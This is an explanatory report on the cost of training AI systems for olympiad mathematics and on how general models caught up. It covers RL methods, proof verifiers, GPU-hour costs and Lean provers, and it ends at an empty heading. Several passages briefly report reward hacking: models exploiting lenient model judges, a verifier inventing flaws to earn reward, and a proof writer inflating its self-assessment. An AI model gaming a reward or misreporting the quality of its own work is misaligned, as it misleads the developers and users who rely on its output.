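# What it costs to train AI for olympiad mathematics, and how soon general models catch up

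## Olympiad contests, reinforcement training and how cost is counted

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for secondary-school students, and AI developers use its problems to test mathematical reasoning. Some developers have trained systems specifically for such problems by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model makes attempts, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Other developers have given the same problems to general-purpose language models. The cost of the first approach and the time the second took to match it are evidence about how much an AI developer gains, and for how long, by paying to reach a capability first.

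### The contest and its medal lines

Seven countries took part in the first IMO, in Romania in 1959. In 2026, 117 teams and 666 contestants competed in Shanghai, both records, according to the MAA's *Team USA takes second place at 67th IMO* (2026). Under the IMO's *Regulations*, contestants sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a limit of four and a half hours. They may bring a ruler and compasses but no calculator, book or computer. Each problem is scored in whole numbers from 0 to 7, so a perfect total is 42.

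IMO contestants write full proofs. Partial progress can earn a few points, but only a complete and correct argument earns full marks. Team leaders and the host's coordinators mark each script separately against an agreed scheme, then settle on a score together. The problems are intended to get harder in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6, so the third problem of each day is usually the hardest.

About half of the contestants receive medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. The gold line therefore marks a rank among that year's students, and it moves with the difficulty of the paper. The jury also has some discretion. Since 2015 it has voted on the numbers of medals without seeing the corresponding scores (Myers, *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*, 2026). Several of the mechanical rules Myers tested would have produced 46 gold medals in 2024, while the jury gave 58.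 The lines for 2024 and 2025 below come from the IMO's *Results*, and those for 2026 from the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026).

| Year | Contestants | Gold medals | Gold line | Silver line | Bronze line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 609 | 58 | 29 | 22 | 16 |
| 2025 | 630 | 72 | 35 | 28 | 19 |
| 2026 | 666 | 55 | 29 | 23 | 16 |

A gold cutoff of 35 points equals five complete solutions, while a cutoff of 29 equals four complete solutions plus one point on another problem. AlphaProof and its geometry partner missed gold by that one point in 2024, when they solved four problems for 28 points (Google DeepMind, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron models that also solved four problems, in 2026,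 and picked up one point on each of the other two. Its 30 points earned gold, but would have earned silver in 2025.

Developers also report results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The Mathematical Association of America sets 15 questions for three hours, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program can mark the paper by comparing numbers, which makes AIME cheap to use in both training and testing. But a model can reach the right number through a bad argument, so a high AIME score is weak evidence about its IMO score. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* that many olympiad solutions reach the correct answer with unjustified steps or missing cases.

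### How developers make a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn a piece of text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous amount of text and adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. NVIDIA pretrained the model described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) on 20 trillion tokens. It has 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for any one token. Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but rather poor at doing what a user asks.

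Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. It adjusts the model in the same way, but on a far smaller set of worked examples for the model to imitate. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a set of about 800,000 examples for a general reasoning model, roughly half of them mathematics. When a stronger model writes the examples, the process is called distillation. Li and colleagues trained their 30-billion-parameter system, SU-01, on 338,000 examples with solutions written by another company's model.

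Reinforcement learning (RL) is usually the last stage of training. It requires a way to score attempts, but not worked solutions. DeepSeek-AI skipped fine-tuning for an experimental model, R1-Zero, and applied RL directly to the base model. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

### One update worked by hand

Take a single problem and have the current model attempt it 16 times, the number that both DeepSeek-AI and Moshkov and colleagues use. Suppose 4 attempts are right and score 1, while 12 are wrong and score 0. The group's mean reward is 4/16, or 0.25. The advantage of an attempt is its own reward minus that mean:

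advantage = reward − group mean

A right attempt gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and a wrong one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The advantages add up to zero, since 4 × 0.75 equals 12 × 0.25. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of right attempts more probable, with weight 0.75, and those of wrong attempts less probable, with weight 0.25. Every token in an attempt carries the same weight, so a clumsy step in a successful solution is reinforced along with the good ones. Such accidents average out only over many attempts.

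Two refinements are common. The first caps how far one update can go. With a 20% cap, a right attempt stops contributing once the new model is 1.2 times as likely to produce it as the old one. The second rescales the advantages. DeepSeek-AI divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here 0.433, which turns +0.75 and −0.25 into +1.73 and −0.58. This gives more weight to rare successes, so a lone right attempt among 16 gets +3.87 instead of +0.94. Li and colleagues leave the division out.

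If all 16 attempts are right or all 16 are wrong, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the scores, though the developer has paid for 16 attempts. This gets expensive on hard problems. If a model has a one in a hundred chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it will fail all 16 about 85% of the time. If the chance is one in a thousand, it will fail all 16 about 98% of the time.

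So the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Moshkov and colleagues kept only the 9,597 problems that Nemotron 3 Ultra solved in one, two or three of four tries. Their training procedure also guards against groups with zero advantage reducing the useful data in each batch. Li and colleagues likewise removed problems that were too easy or too hard for their model. A set chosen this way becomes less suitable as the model improves, and choosing it also takes computation.

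In practice, each update combines attempts at many problems. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 problems per step and 16 attempts at each problem. That comes to about 5.3 million attempts, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. Much of the hardware in such a run goes to generating attempts. Moshkov and colleagues used 128 machines to adjust the model, 128 to generate attempts and 16 to judge them.

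### Two kinds of verifier

All of this depends on the verifier, the program or model that decides whether an attempt is right. If a problem has a numerical answer, the verifier can compare the attempt's answer with a key. Proofs have no answer key, so developers check them in two other ways.

One way to provide the reward is with a proof checker. The system writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, which Google DeepMind used for AlphaProof, and a computer checks every step. The checker rejects false steps, so the reward is hard to cheat. But someone has to state the problem in Lean first, and a mistake there yields a valid proof of the wrong statement. People translated the 2024 IMO problems by hand. Human-written Lean text is also scarce, which limits what a model can learn by imitation.

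The other is a model acting as judge, which reads a proof in ordinary prose and scores it. This needs no translation, but judges sometimes accept incorrect proofs and reject correct ones. Moshkov and colleagues measured how often this happened on 300 proofs, most of them difficult. The general version of Nemotron 3 Ultra judged each proof eight times and accepted it only if all eight votes were favorable. It accepted 31.6% of the incorrect proofs and rejected 22.8% of the correct ones. The panel used at the contest required 16 unanimous votes from two specially trained versions. It accepted only 1.1% of the incorrect proofs but rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. That may be acceptable for a search that can revise and resubmit, because a wrong rejection only prolongs the search, while a wrong acceptance ends it.

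That audit judged correctness using a jury of three other models, so its error rates could be off, and some evidence suggests they are. At IMO 2026, the system's own judges and the outside jury both gave its work about 32 points, while the official graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where both sets of models gave more credit than the official graders, who awarded one point for each proof, so scores from model judges deserve the most suspicion on the hardest problems.

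A judge's errors do more damage in training than in testing because RL pushes the model towards whatever the judge rewards, a problem usually called reward hacking. DeepSeek-AI avoided model judges for reasoning tasks for this reason. When it used a model to judge general helpfulness, the reward rose while performance on programming problems fell. Li and colleagues used a model to judge proofs, but first replaced malformed outputs that it might have wrongly rewarded.

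### Computation after training

After training fixes a model's parameters, a developer can still choose how much computation to spend on each problem, known as test-time compute. The developer can sample hundreds of attempts, have judges criticise them, and ask the model to revise the best. SU-01 scored 57.6% on a benchmark of olympiad proofs when it answered directly and 70.2% with a loop of checking and revision. On the 2025 IMO problems, the loop raised its score from above the bronze threshold to 35 points, the gold threshold.

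Results also depend on how long a system is allowed to run. Google DeepMind's systems took up to three days on some of the 2024 problems, while students had four and a half hours for each set of three. Moshkov and colleagues kept to the contest's time limit for their official score, then let the search continue. After about eight and a half hours, it produced a new solution to Problem 6. Independent mathematicians gave it 4 points, compared with the official score of 1. A claim that a system "reached gold" is incomplete without the time and number of chips it used.

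### Three layers of cost

The bill for any of these systems has three layers: the base model it inherits, the training added on top, and the run on each problem. DeepSeek's models make a convenient example of the first two because the company published the hours. (R1 is a general reasoning model and no olympiad specialist, so its bill illustrates the method and should not stand in for the cost of one.)

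For the added training, DeepSeek-AI ran 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours to make R1-Zero, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). R1 took about 80 hours on the same chips, or 41,000 GPU-hours, and preparing the fine-tuning data took another 5,000. The total is 147,000 GPU-hours, which costs $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour.

The base model cost far more to train. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a figure of 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at the same rental rate. The added training for R1 cost about 5% as much. The published figures therefore support a cost for R1 of either $0.3 million, counting only the added training, or $5.9 million, including the base model.

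The right total depends on the question. A team that downloads a free base model pays nothing for it, so the last two layers cover the cost of adding olympiad ability to an existing model. The cost of starting from nothing includes all three. It can also be hard to separate what a team inherits from what it adds. Moshkov and colleagues began with a finished version of Nemotron 3 Ultra, which NVIDIA had already put through fine-tuning, RL and distillation from more than ten specialised teacher models. They then fine-tuned one copy on proofs written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model that another company had paid to train.

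The third layer recurs with every new problem. For the six problems of IMO 2026, the Nemotron system used about 4,785 GPU-hours on NVIDIA's GB200 chips. It had the proofs it eventually submitted after 1,464 of those hours, and used the rest to finish rounds of search already under way and to look for better proofs of Problems 3 and 6. Reaching the submitted proof took 12 GPU-hours for Problem 1 and 613 for Problem 6.

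### From chip-hours to dollars

The conversion is a multiplication, number of chips × hours × hourly price, and each term can mislead.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a cloud company's rates from 28 April 2026, which were $2.49 an hour for one version of NVIDIA's H100 chip and $2.69 for another. At $2.49 an hour, R1's 147,000 hours would have cost $366,000, a quarter more than the published figure. Older chips rent for less and do less computation in an hour. One project listed in the paper spent about $4,500 on 3,800 hours of the older A100, or $1.18 an hour. A total that mixes hours from different generations of chip has no clear meaning, so a cost figure should name the chip.

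Some of the GPU-hour figures are estimates. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* inferred them from a project's training scripts when the project had not published them. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) includes a table of training costs that lists about 258,000 H800 GPU-hours for the RL stage of MiniMax-M1, which matches 512 chips running continuously for three weeks.

A reported cost can also leave out the time chips sit idle. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), an account of an AI-assisted biology project, reports a cost of $4,040 for 2,020 GPU-hours at $2.00 each, counting only the time chips were working. On average, 3 of the project's 8 chips were busy when usage was measured, so a bill for the whole machine over the same period would have been more than two and a half times as large.

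Failed and exploratory runs can use more compute than all the published experiments. The appendix to *DeepLoop* (2026), a paper on a new model design, lists about 3,700 GPU-hours for the reported experiments and about 7,000 more for trials left out of the main text, which makes the total 2.9 times the reported figure. DeepSeek's figure for its base model leaves out earlier research and test runs, and its table for R1 does not list preparatory experiments on a smaller model. DeepSeek's ratio may differ from *DeepLoop*'s, but published training costs are best read as the cost of repeating a run that already works.

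None of these totals include salaries. If ten engineers each cost their employer $300,000 a year, one month of their time costs $250,000, not far below the total chip cost of R1's added training. For a small training run, staff may well cost more than chips.

### Specialists, general models and catch-up time

A specialist system is one whose training or search was built mainly for mathematics, whatever model it started from. A general model is one that its developer trained and offers for many kinds of task, used with no further training for mathematics. These are the ends of a range. General models have seen plenty of mathematics, as R1's fine-tuning data shows. Li and colleagues call their approach "specializable-generalist" because they trained a broadly capable model for olympiad proofs while keeping science, programming and ordinary chat in the training mix. A general model placed inside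 a search procedure written for olympiad proofs also falls between the two ends, and a fair comparison has to describe both the model and the procedure.

Catch-up time is the time between the first system of any kind reaching a stated level and the first system of another stated class reaching it. The result can depend heavily on the level chosen. AlphaProof and its partner scored 28 points in July 2024. If the level is 28 points, language models caught up about a year later, when they won gold in July 2025 with proofs in ordinary prose. If the level is gold, the 2024 system fell one point short, so there was no lead to close.

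The catch-up time also depends on which systems count as general models. An experimental model that only its developer can run will usually reach a given level before any model on public sale, so counting it shortens the catch-up time. Counting a general model with an elaborate search built around it does too.

The live IMO is held once a year, so it can only measure the gap between two classes of system in whole years. If one class first succeeds in one July and the other the following July, and both were entered every year, the true gap could be anything from almost nothing to almost two years. A benchmark of old problems can be run on any day and so gives more precise dates, but the problems may have been in a newer model's training text. DeepSeek-AI removed passages that shared ten-word sequences with its test questions, but acknowledges that this filter would have missed paraphrases.

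## What developers report about formal proof systems

AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that fell one point short of gold at IMO 2024, writes its proofs in the formal language Lean. Sixteen months after the contest, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues explained in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025) how they trained it and how much chip time the main stages took.

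### Proving as a game for one player

To prove a statement in Lean, a person applies tactics, which are short commands that each change what remains to be proved. AlphaProof treats this as a single-player game. The position is the current list of assumptions and goals, and each move is a tactic. The game ends when the proof is complete or the computation budget runs out. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so shorter proofs score higher.

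Some tactics split a goal into several parts, each of which needs its own proof. AlphaProof then counts only the tactics in the longest of these proofs. If one part needs three more tactics and the other needs seven, the score is −7, although the whole proof needs ten more. Two parts of five tactics each would score −5, so the scoring favours splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

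A neural network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search uses both outputs to decide which line of proof to extend. Leaving out one tuning setting, it gives each tactic *a* in position *s* the value

Q(s,a) + c(s) × π(a|s) × √N(s) ÷ (N(s,a) + 1)

and follows the tactic with the highest total. Q is larger when a tactic seems to lead to a proof in fewer steps. The rest is a bonus for exploration, in which π is the probability the network gives the tactic, N(s) counts how often the search has followed any tactic from this position, N(s,a) counts how often it has followed this one, and c(s) sets the size of the bonus.

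For example, suppose two tactics have probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, and c(s) is 1. The search has tried the first tactic eight times and the second once. The first gets a bonus of 0.6 × 3 ÷ 9 = 0.2, and the second gets 0.3 × 3 ÷ 2 = 0.45. The search therefore tries the less likely tactic next, unless the first looks clearly closer to a proof.

### The stages of training

The network was first pretrained on about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text, with roughly 50 passes over the data. It then underwent supervised fine-tuning on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's public library. Those steps contain only about 5 million tokens of tactics, so imitating them could teach the network Lean's syntax and common proof steps but probably not much olympiad mathematics.

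Most of the learning came from RL, over about a million training steps. Many copies of the prover attempted problems in parallel, and Lean checked the results. The training program then adjusted the network to make the tactics in successful proofs more likely and to improve its estimates of the steps remaining. It discarded failed attempts, whereas the method used for DeepSeek's R1 also updates the model on wrong attempts.

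Under both methods, the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. To limit this waste, a scheduling program prioritized new problems and those the prover solved only some of the time. It lowered the priority of problems the prover always solved or kept failing. It also allowed a longer search after each failure, up to a cap. The scheduler repeated this selection throughout training, unlike a filter applied once beforehand.

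### Translating problems into Lean

A prover needs a supply of statements to prove, whereas a board-game program can generate all its training games from one starting position. People had written far too few statements in Lean, so Google DeepMind trained a version of its general model Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, a task called autoformalization.

Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand and wrote out their reasoning for about 50 of them. Gemini used those explanations as a pattern to write more, which gave about 7,000 examples for training the translator. The translator then produced new versions of problems that already had a trusted Lean version, and AlphaProof tried to prove the new versions equivalent to the trusted ones. The successful translations were added to the training set, which grew to about 70,000 examples.

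The finished translator turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, many of them wrong. Just before IMO 2024, it correctly translated 60% of a test set of 50 IMO problems, with one attempt at each. It got 81.3% right in algebra and 33.3% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangements.

Errors at this rate did less harm in training than one might expect. The scheduler randomly assigned the prover to prove or disprove a statement, so a problem made false by mistranslation could still be a useful exercise. Such errors matter more to a user who wants the original problem solved. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple system that lets general models work in Lean, which exposed several such errors in a public collection of research conjectures. The collection's version of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous statement in topology, was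 missing a hypothesis, and the system produced a short disproof of the statement as written.

### The training bill

Hubert and colleagues report the computing used in three stages in TPU-days. A TPU-day is one Google AI chip running for one day. Google Cloud's *Cloud Tensor Processing Units (TPUs)* lists the v6e chip (Trillium) for rent at $2.70 an hour.

| Stage | TPU-days | TPU-hours | Cost at $2.70 an hour |
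|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on human Lean proofs | 10 | 240 | about $650 |
| Translating problems | 100,000 | 2,400,000 | $6.5 million |
| Main RL | 80,000 | 1,920,000 | $5.2 million |
| Total | 180,010 | 4,320,240 | $11.7 million |

A customer who commits to one year pays $1.89 an hour, which brings the total to $8.2 million. With a three-year commitment, the rate is $1.22 and the total is $5.3 million. Google DeepMind uses its parent company's chips and presumably pays less than any of these rates, so the range estimates what an outsider would pay. It also assumes that the translation ran on v6e chips, since Hubert and colleagues name v6e for the main RL but do not name a chip for the translation.

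Translating the problems into Lean cost more than training on them. Each Lean statement took about 108 chip-seconds on average, or 8 cents at the list price, which comes to about $6.50 for each original problem. The translation figure covers the whole project, including repeat passes made as the translator improved. A team that started with a good translator would presumably need fewer passes.

The total excludes pretraining, any failed or exploratory runs of the prover, and staff time. It also excludes the cost of building Gemini, which supplied the translator, the guesses at answers and the practice problems described below. The prover that took part in the 2024 contest came from a "similar" training process, so its cost may have differed. Even so, at list price AlphaProof's specialist training cost about 40 times the $294,000 that DeepSeek-AI gave for the training it added to make R1.

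### What more computation bought

After training, AlphaProof can use more compute on a hard problem either by searching longer with the same network or by training further. Google DeepMind calls the second method test-time RL.

Test-time RL begins with Gemini writing variants of the target problem in Lean. These may be simpler or more general, or they may isolate a step that could be useful in the proof. A set of 791 example pairs shows Gemini what a useful variant looks like, and the more promising variants seed further rounds, up to 15 in all. This produces hundreds of thousands of variants per problem. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on them with the same RL procedure as before, while also attempting the target. Work on the problem stops once it proves the target.

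Hubert and colleagues measured the effect on 258 past IMO problems, which experts had translated into Lean, and on 189 problems from the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. They left out IMO geometry because Mathlib lacked the definitions needed to state many of those problems. They also removed documents resembling the test problems from the material they translated for training. The prices below use the $2.70 rate.

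| Average budget per problem | Price | Past IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, search only | $0.09 | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours, search only | $32 | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, test-time RL | $3,240 | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, test-time RL | $32,400 | 58.3% | 56.1% |

On the IMO set, moving from 2 minutes to 12 hours added about 27 solved problems, at an average of about 5 TPU-days of extra computation each. Moving to 50 TPU-days added about 26 more, at roughly 490 TPU-days each. The last step added 11, at over 10,000 TPU-days each, or close to $700,000 at list price. Returns fell less steeply on the Putnam set, where the last step added about 20 problems out of 189.

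These tests used an average of 500 TPU-days on each of 258 problems, or 129,000 TPU-days in total. That is about 1.6 times the compute used in the main RL run, and the training figure doesn't include it. For a system of this kind, the compute needed to reach a given score therefore depends as much on how many hard problems the developer wants solved as on training.

The extra computation helped more in some subjects than in others. With test-time RL, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the number theory problems and 72.6% of the algebra problems, but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems. Part of the weakness may come from the translator, which also performed worst in combinatorics and so supplied poorer training problems. Combinatorics may also be harder to prove in Lean, and the experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

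Training also reduced the amount of search each later run needed. The final network solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 steps of search, and earlier versions could not reach that rate even with far more steps. A developer that expects to attempt many problems can therefore recover some of the cost of RL through shorter searches.

### The contest run in 2024

At IMO 2024, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean after their release. The judges had advised testing whether AlphaProof could prove a formal statement, so it did not have to translate the problems as well. Problem 5, a combinatorics problem, took the experts more than a day to formalize. As a side experiment, Google DeepMind ran its own translator, which succeeded on Problems 1, 2 and 6, the same three that AlphaProof went on to solve.

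Four of the five problems asked for an answer, such as every function with a certain property, as well as a proof. Lean can only check a definite claim, so Gemini 1.5 Pro produced 500 candidate answers, which included the right one every time. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. This eliminated 99% of the wrong answers for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6, the hardest of the contest.

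Each of the three proofs then took two to three days of test-time RL. Hubert and colleagues do not give the number of chips, so the cost of the contest run is unknown. The benchmark budgets cannot be used to estimate it, because they are in TPU-days (chips multiplied by days) and the contest figure is only in days. Three days on 100 chips would be 300 TPU-days, or about $19,000 at list price. Three days on 2,000 chips would be 6,000 TPU-days, or about $390,000.

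### How AlphaGeometry 2 made its own training data

The fourth solution in 2024 came from AlphaGeometry 2, a specialist system for plane geometry. Its symbolic engine uses fixed rules to derive every fact it can from a diagram. The engine often cannot finish a proof without an extra point in the diagram, so a language model suggests points to add. Google DeepMind reports that the system solved the 2024 problem within 19 seconds of receiving the formal statement.

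In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) report generating about 300 million training theorems without starting from any human problems. A program draws a random diagram, and the engine derives all the facts it can. For each fact, another program works backwards to find which points and assumptions the proof used, and drops the rest. If the proof needs a point that the statement does not mention, that point becomes an example of a useful extra construction. The first AlphaGeometry tried removing different subsets of points, which became impractical for large diagrams. AlphaGeometry2 tests the points one at a time, so the number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of points.

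The language model learned from these theorems by next-token prediction, so AlphaGeometry 2 is a specialist trained without RL. Chervonyi and colleagues suggest RL only as a possible improvement. In their tests on 50 formal versions of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, the engine alone solved 16 and the full system solved 42. OpenAI's o1 and a reasoning version of Gemini, both general models, solved none.

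With one language model and a basic search, the system solved 27 of the 50 problems after only 250 training steps, or about 200 million tokens. The engine alone solved 16, and the full system eventually solved 42. The main text identifies the training chip as an older TPU, the v4, but doesn't give the total chip-hours. The approach also depends on an engine that can generate true theorems at low cost. Geometry has had such engines for decades, while AlphaProof's developers had to gather a million problems written by people.

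### Later Lean provers

Developers of later provers have mostly reported results on PutnamBench, a set of 672 Putnam problems stated in Lean. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces the PutnamBench leaderboard as of January 2026, including what each system spent per problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2 are language models trained to write Lean proofs, and the two Seed-Provers come from ByteDance. Aleph Prover, from Logical Intelligence, plans a proof in parts and checks them in Lean. Its developers paired it with OpenAI's general model GPT-5.2.

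| System | Problems solved out of 672 | Reported budget per problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 47 | 1,024 attempts |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 | 184 attempts |
| Seed-Prover | 329 | its "medium" setting |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 581 | 10 days on one H20 chip |
| Aleph Prover, $1,400 limit | 668 | $68 on average |

The last column mixes units that can't be converted into one another. An attempt may be one proof written straight through or a long session of repairs. Moalla and colleagues point out that one attempt by Goedel-Architect can include 16 revisions of its proof plan, while one attempt by another system allows 50 rounds of work, yet the developers of both report a single attempt. They add that earlier work on theorem proving focused more on how many problems a system solved than on what the runs cost.

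A trained prover can still need a great deal of computation on each problem. Seed-Prover 1.5 had a budget of ten days on an NVIDIA H20 per problem, or 240 GPU-hours. Even at the $2.49 an hour that one cloud company charged for the more powerful H100, that is roughly $600. If the system used its full budget on every problem, the whole benchmark took about 161,000 GPU-hours. That is more than the 147,000 that DeepSeek-AI reported for R1's added training, though the H20 is a weaker chip.

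AlphaProof was well ahead of the earliest of these systems. Hubert and colleagues checked DeepSeek-Prover-V2's published proofs against their own set of 189 Putnam problems and found it had solved 5.3%. AlphaProof solved 27.9% of the same set with two chip-minutes per problem. Its large training run may be one reason, and its tree search, which gets feedback from Lean after every tactic, may be another. The comparison does not show how much each contributed.

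By October 2026 the top scores on the benchmark were at or near the maximum. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong et al., 2026) lists a perfect 672 for Harmonic, the company that makes the prover Aristotle, and 658 for an open prover from the French company Mistral. The paper marks Aleph Prover, Seed-Prover 1.5 and Harmonic's system as closed. Outsiders can check a closed system's proofs in Lean, but they cannot rerun the system to find out what a proof costs.

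### AxiomProver

The startup Axiom Math has published a good deal about its AxiomProver system without revealing the cost. The system accepts a problem in ordinary or formal language and tries to return two files, one stating the problem in Lean and the other containing the proof, according to an appendix to *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields* (Ono and Zhang, 2026). A separate checker verifies each step (Axios, *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026). AxiomProver therefore does the translation into Lean that people did for AlphaProof in 2024.

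Axiom entered AxiomProver in the 2025 Putnam and received the problems from an official proctor as each session began. AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 problems during the exam and the other 4 over the following days, Axiom reports in *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). The company's own mathematicians were surprised by some of its solutions, including the one to Problem A6, which almost no one in the office had solved.

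The accompanying release, *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, gives the minutes and tokens for every problem. The times range from 43 to 518 minutes, and the tokens total about 105 million. Problem A5 had the longest run, and its counting argument, which takes a couple of paragraphs in English, became 2,054 lines of Lean. The minutes probably sum parallel work, because Problem B5 is listed at 354 minutes, yet Axiom counts it among those solved during the exam, whose sessions last three hours.

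None of this can be converted into dollars, because the release describes AxiomProver as an ensemble of several agents but does not give the models they use, the models' sizes or any training costs. Moalla and colleagues found that output tokens can cost up to 100 times as much as input the provider has already stored, so a token count alone is a poor guide to price. Axiom promised a technical report in January 2026, but in October Zhang and colleagues still described the public release as a set of proofs without a full description of the system.

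### How much of this an academic group could afford

Hubert and colleagues write that AlphaProof's specialist training "is likely beyond the reach of most academic research groups." One successful pass costs $5 million to $12 million in chip rental, so their claim is hard to dispute. They expect the cost to fall, because the first demonstration of a capability often takes an investment that others can later reduce.

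For formal proof, much of that reduction came from skipping specialist training. Goedel-Architect is a search procedure built around general models. It drafts a plan of intermediate results and sends separate agents to prove them. Using DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model that anyone can download, it solved 597 PutnamBench problems with up to four runs each and help from proofs in ordinary language. Moalla and colleagues estimate the cost at $1.47 a problem, or just under $1,000 for the whole benchmark. AlphaProof solved 56.1% of its 189 Putnam problems at its largest budget, which would cost about $6.1 million at list price for the full set.

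A more direct comparison uses 100 research conjectures that mathematicians have already settled. AlphaProof solved 50 of them. DeepSeek V4 Flash, running in the simple system that Moalla and colleagues built, also solved 50, with an estimated cost cap of less than $0.30 a problem.

Both comparisons somewhat favor the newer systems. DeepSeek V4 Flash's pretraining data may have included solutions to old Putnam problems and settled conjectures, whereas AlphaProof's developers kept Lean proofs of their test problems out of its training data. The price of a run, about a dollar, also covers little or none of what DeepSeek spent to create the model. An academic group can now afford to use such a model for formal proof, but this is little evidence that it could afford to train one.

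New problems are a better test of ability, and results on them were less impressive at first. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) reports solving 11 of 12 problems on the 2025 Putnam, the same score as Seed-Prover 1.5. For four of the eleven, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied an initial proof in ordinary language. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, held after the training data cutoff of every model involved, it solved three of six problems and needed an initial proof from Gemini for all three.

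## What developers report about systems that write proofs in ordinary language

A developer who trains a model to write proofs in ordinary prose, like those Gemini supplied for Goedel-Architect, must also find or train a judge for them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold with prose proofs in July 2025. The most detailed public accounts of training such models cover three later systems: DeepSeekMath-V2 from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, SU-01 from Shanghai AI Laboratory and four universities, and NVIDIA's Nemotron system.

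### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to judge proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe a model that writes proofs and judges them. They wanted a trained judge because models rewarded only for final answers often accept proofs with obvious logical errors.

DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from the contest pages of Art of Problem Solving, an online community for competition mathematics. It favored olympiads, team selection tests and problems set since 2010 that ask for a proof. One of its earlier models drafted proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound proof with small errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal flaw.

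The team then used RL to train a verifier that reads a proof, lists its flaws and predicts the expert's score. Provided the output follows the required format, the reward is

reward = 1 − |predicted score − expert score|

For a proof that the experts scored 0, a prediction of 0.5 earns half the reward and a prediction of 1 earns nothing.

Under this reward, a verifier can earn full marks by predicting the right score for a bad proof while listing flaws that the proof does not have. Experts therefore scored the critiques too, and the team trained another model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the flaws in a critique are real and justify the score. The team then multiplied the verifier's score reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in predicting scores. But those ratings came from the meta-verifier,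 so part of the rise may reflect the verifier adapting to that model's quirks.

### How the proof writer and the verifier improve together

The verifier then supplied the reward for training a proof writer. Left to assess its own work, the writer tended to call a proof correct even when the verifier easily found errors. Shao and colleagues therefore had it write a proof followed by an assessment of that proof, and rewarded both:

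reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score

The assessment score depends on how close the writer's own score comes to the verifier's, and on the meta-verifier's rating of the assessment. Suppose that rating is always 1. A writer that submits a worthless proof earns 0 if it rates the proof perfect and 0.24 if it rates it worthless. For a proof worth 0.5, it earns 0.50 by giving itself full marks and 0.62 by giving the correct score. An accurate assessment therefore earns more than an inflated one, but only a correct proof with a correct assessment earns 1.

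In each training cycle, the team trained the verifier first and then trained the proof writer, starting from the verifier's parameters. A better writer makes subtler mistakes, which the team used to train the verifier further. Someone still had to label those proofs, and labeling gets slower as the errors get harder to see.

The team gradually automated the labeling of proofs. The verifier writes many critiques of each new proof, and the meta-verifier checks those that report a flaw. If enough of the harshest critiques hold up, the proof gets their score. If no reported flaw holds up, the proof gets a score of 1. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. In the last two cycles, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely, and Shao and colleagues found that its labels agreed well with expert judgment. However, if every critique misses a flaw, the flawed proof enters the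 training data labeled as correct.

### What DeepSeekMath-V2 achieved

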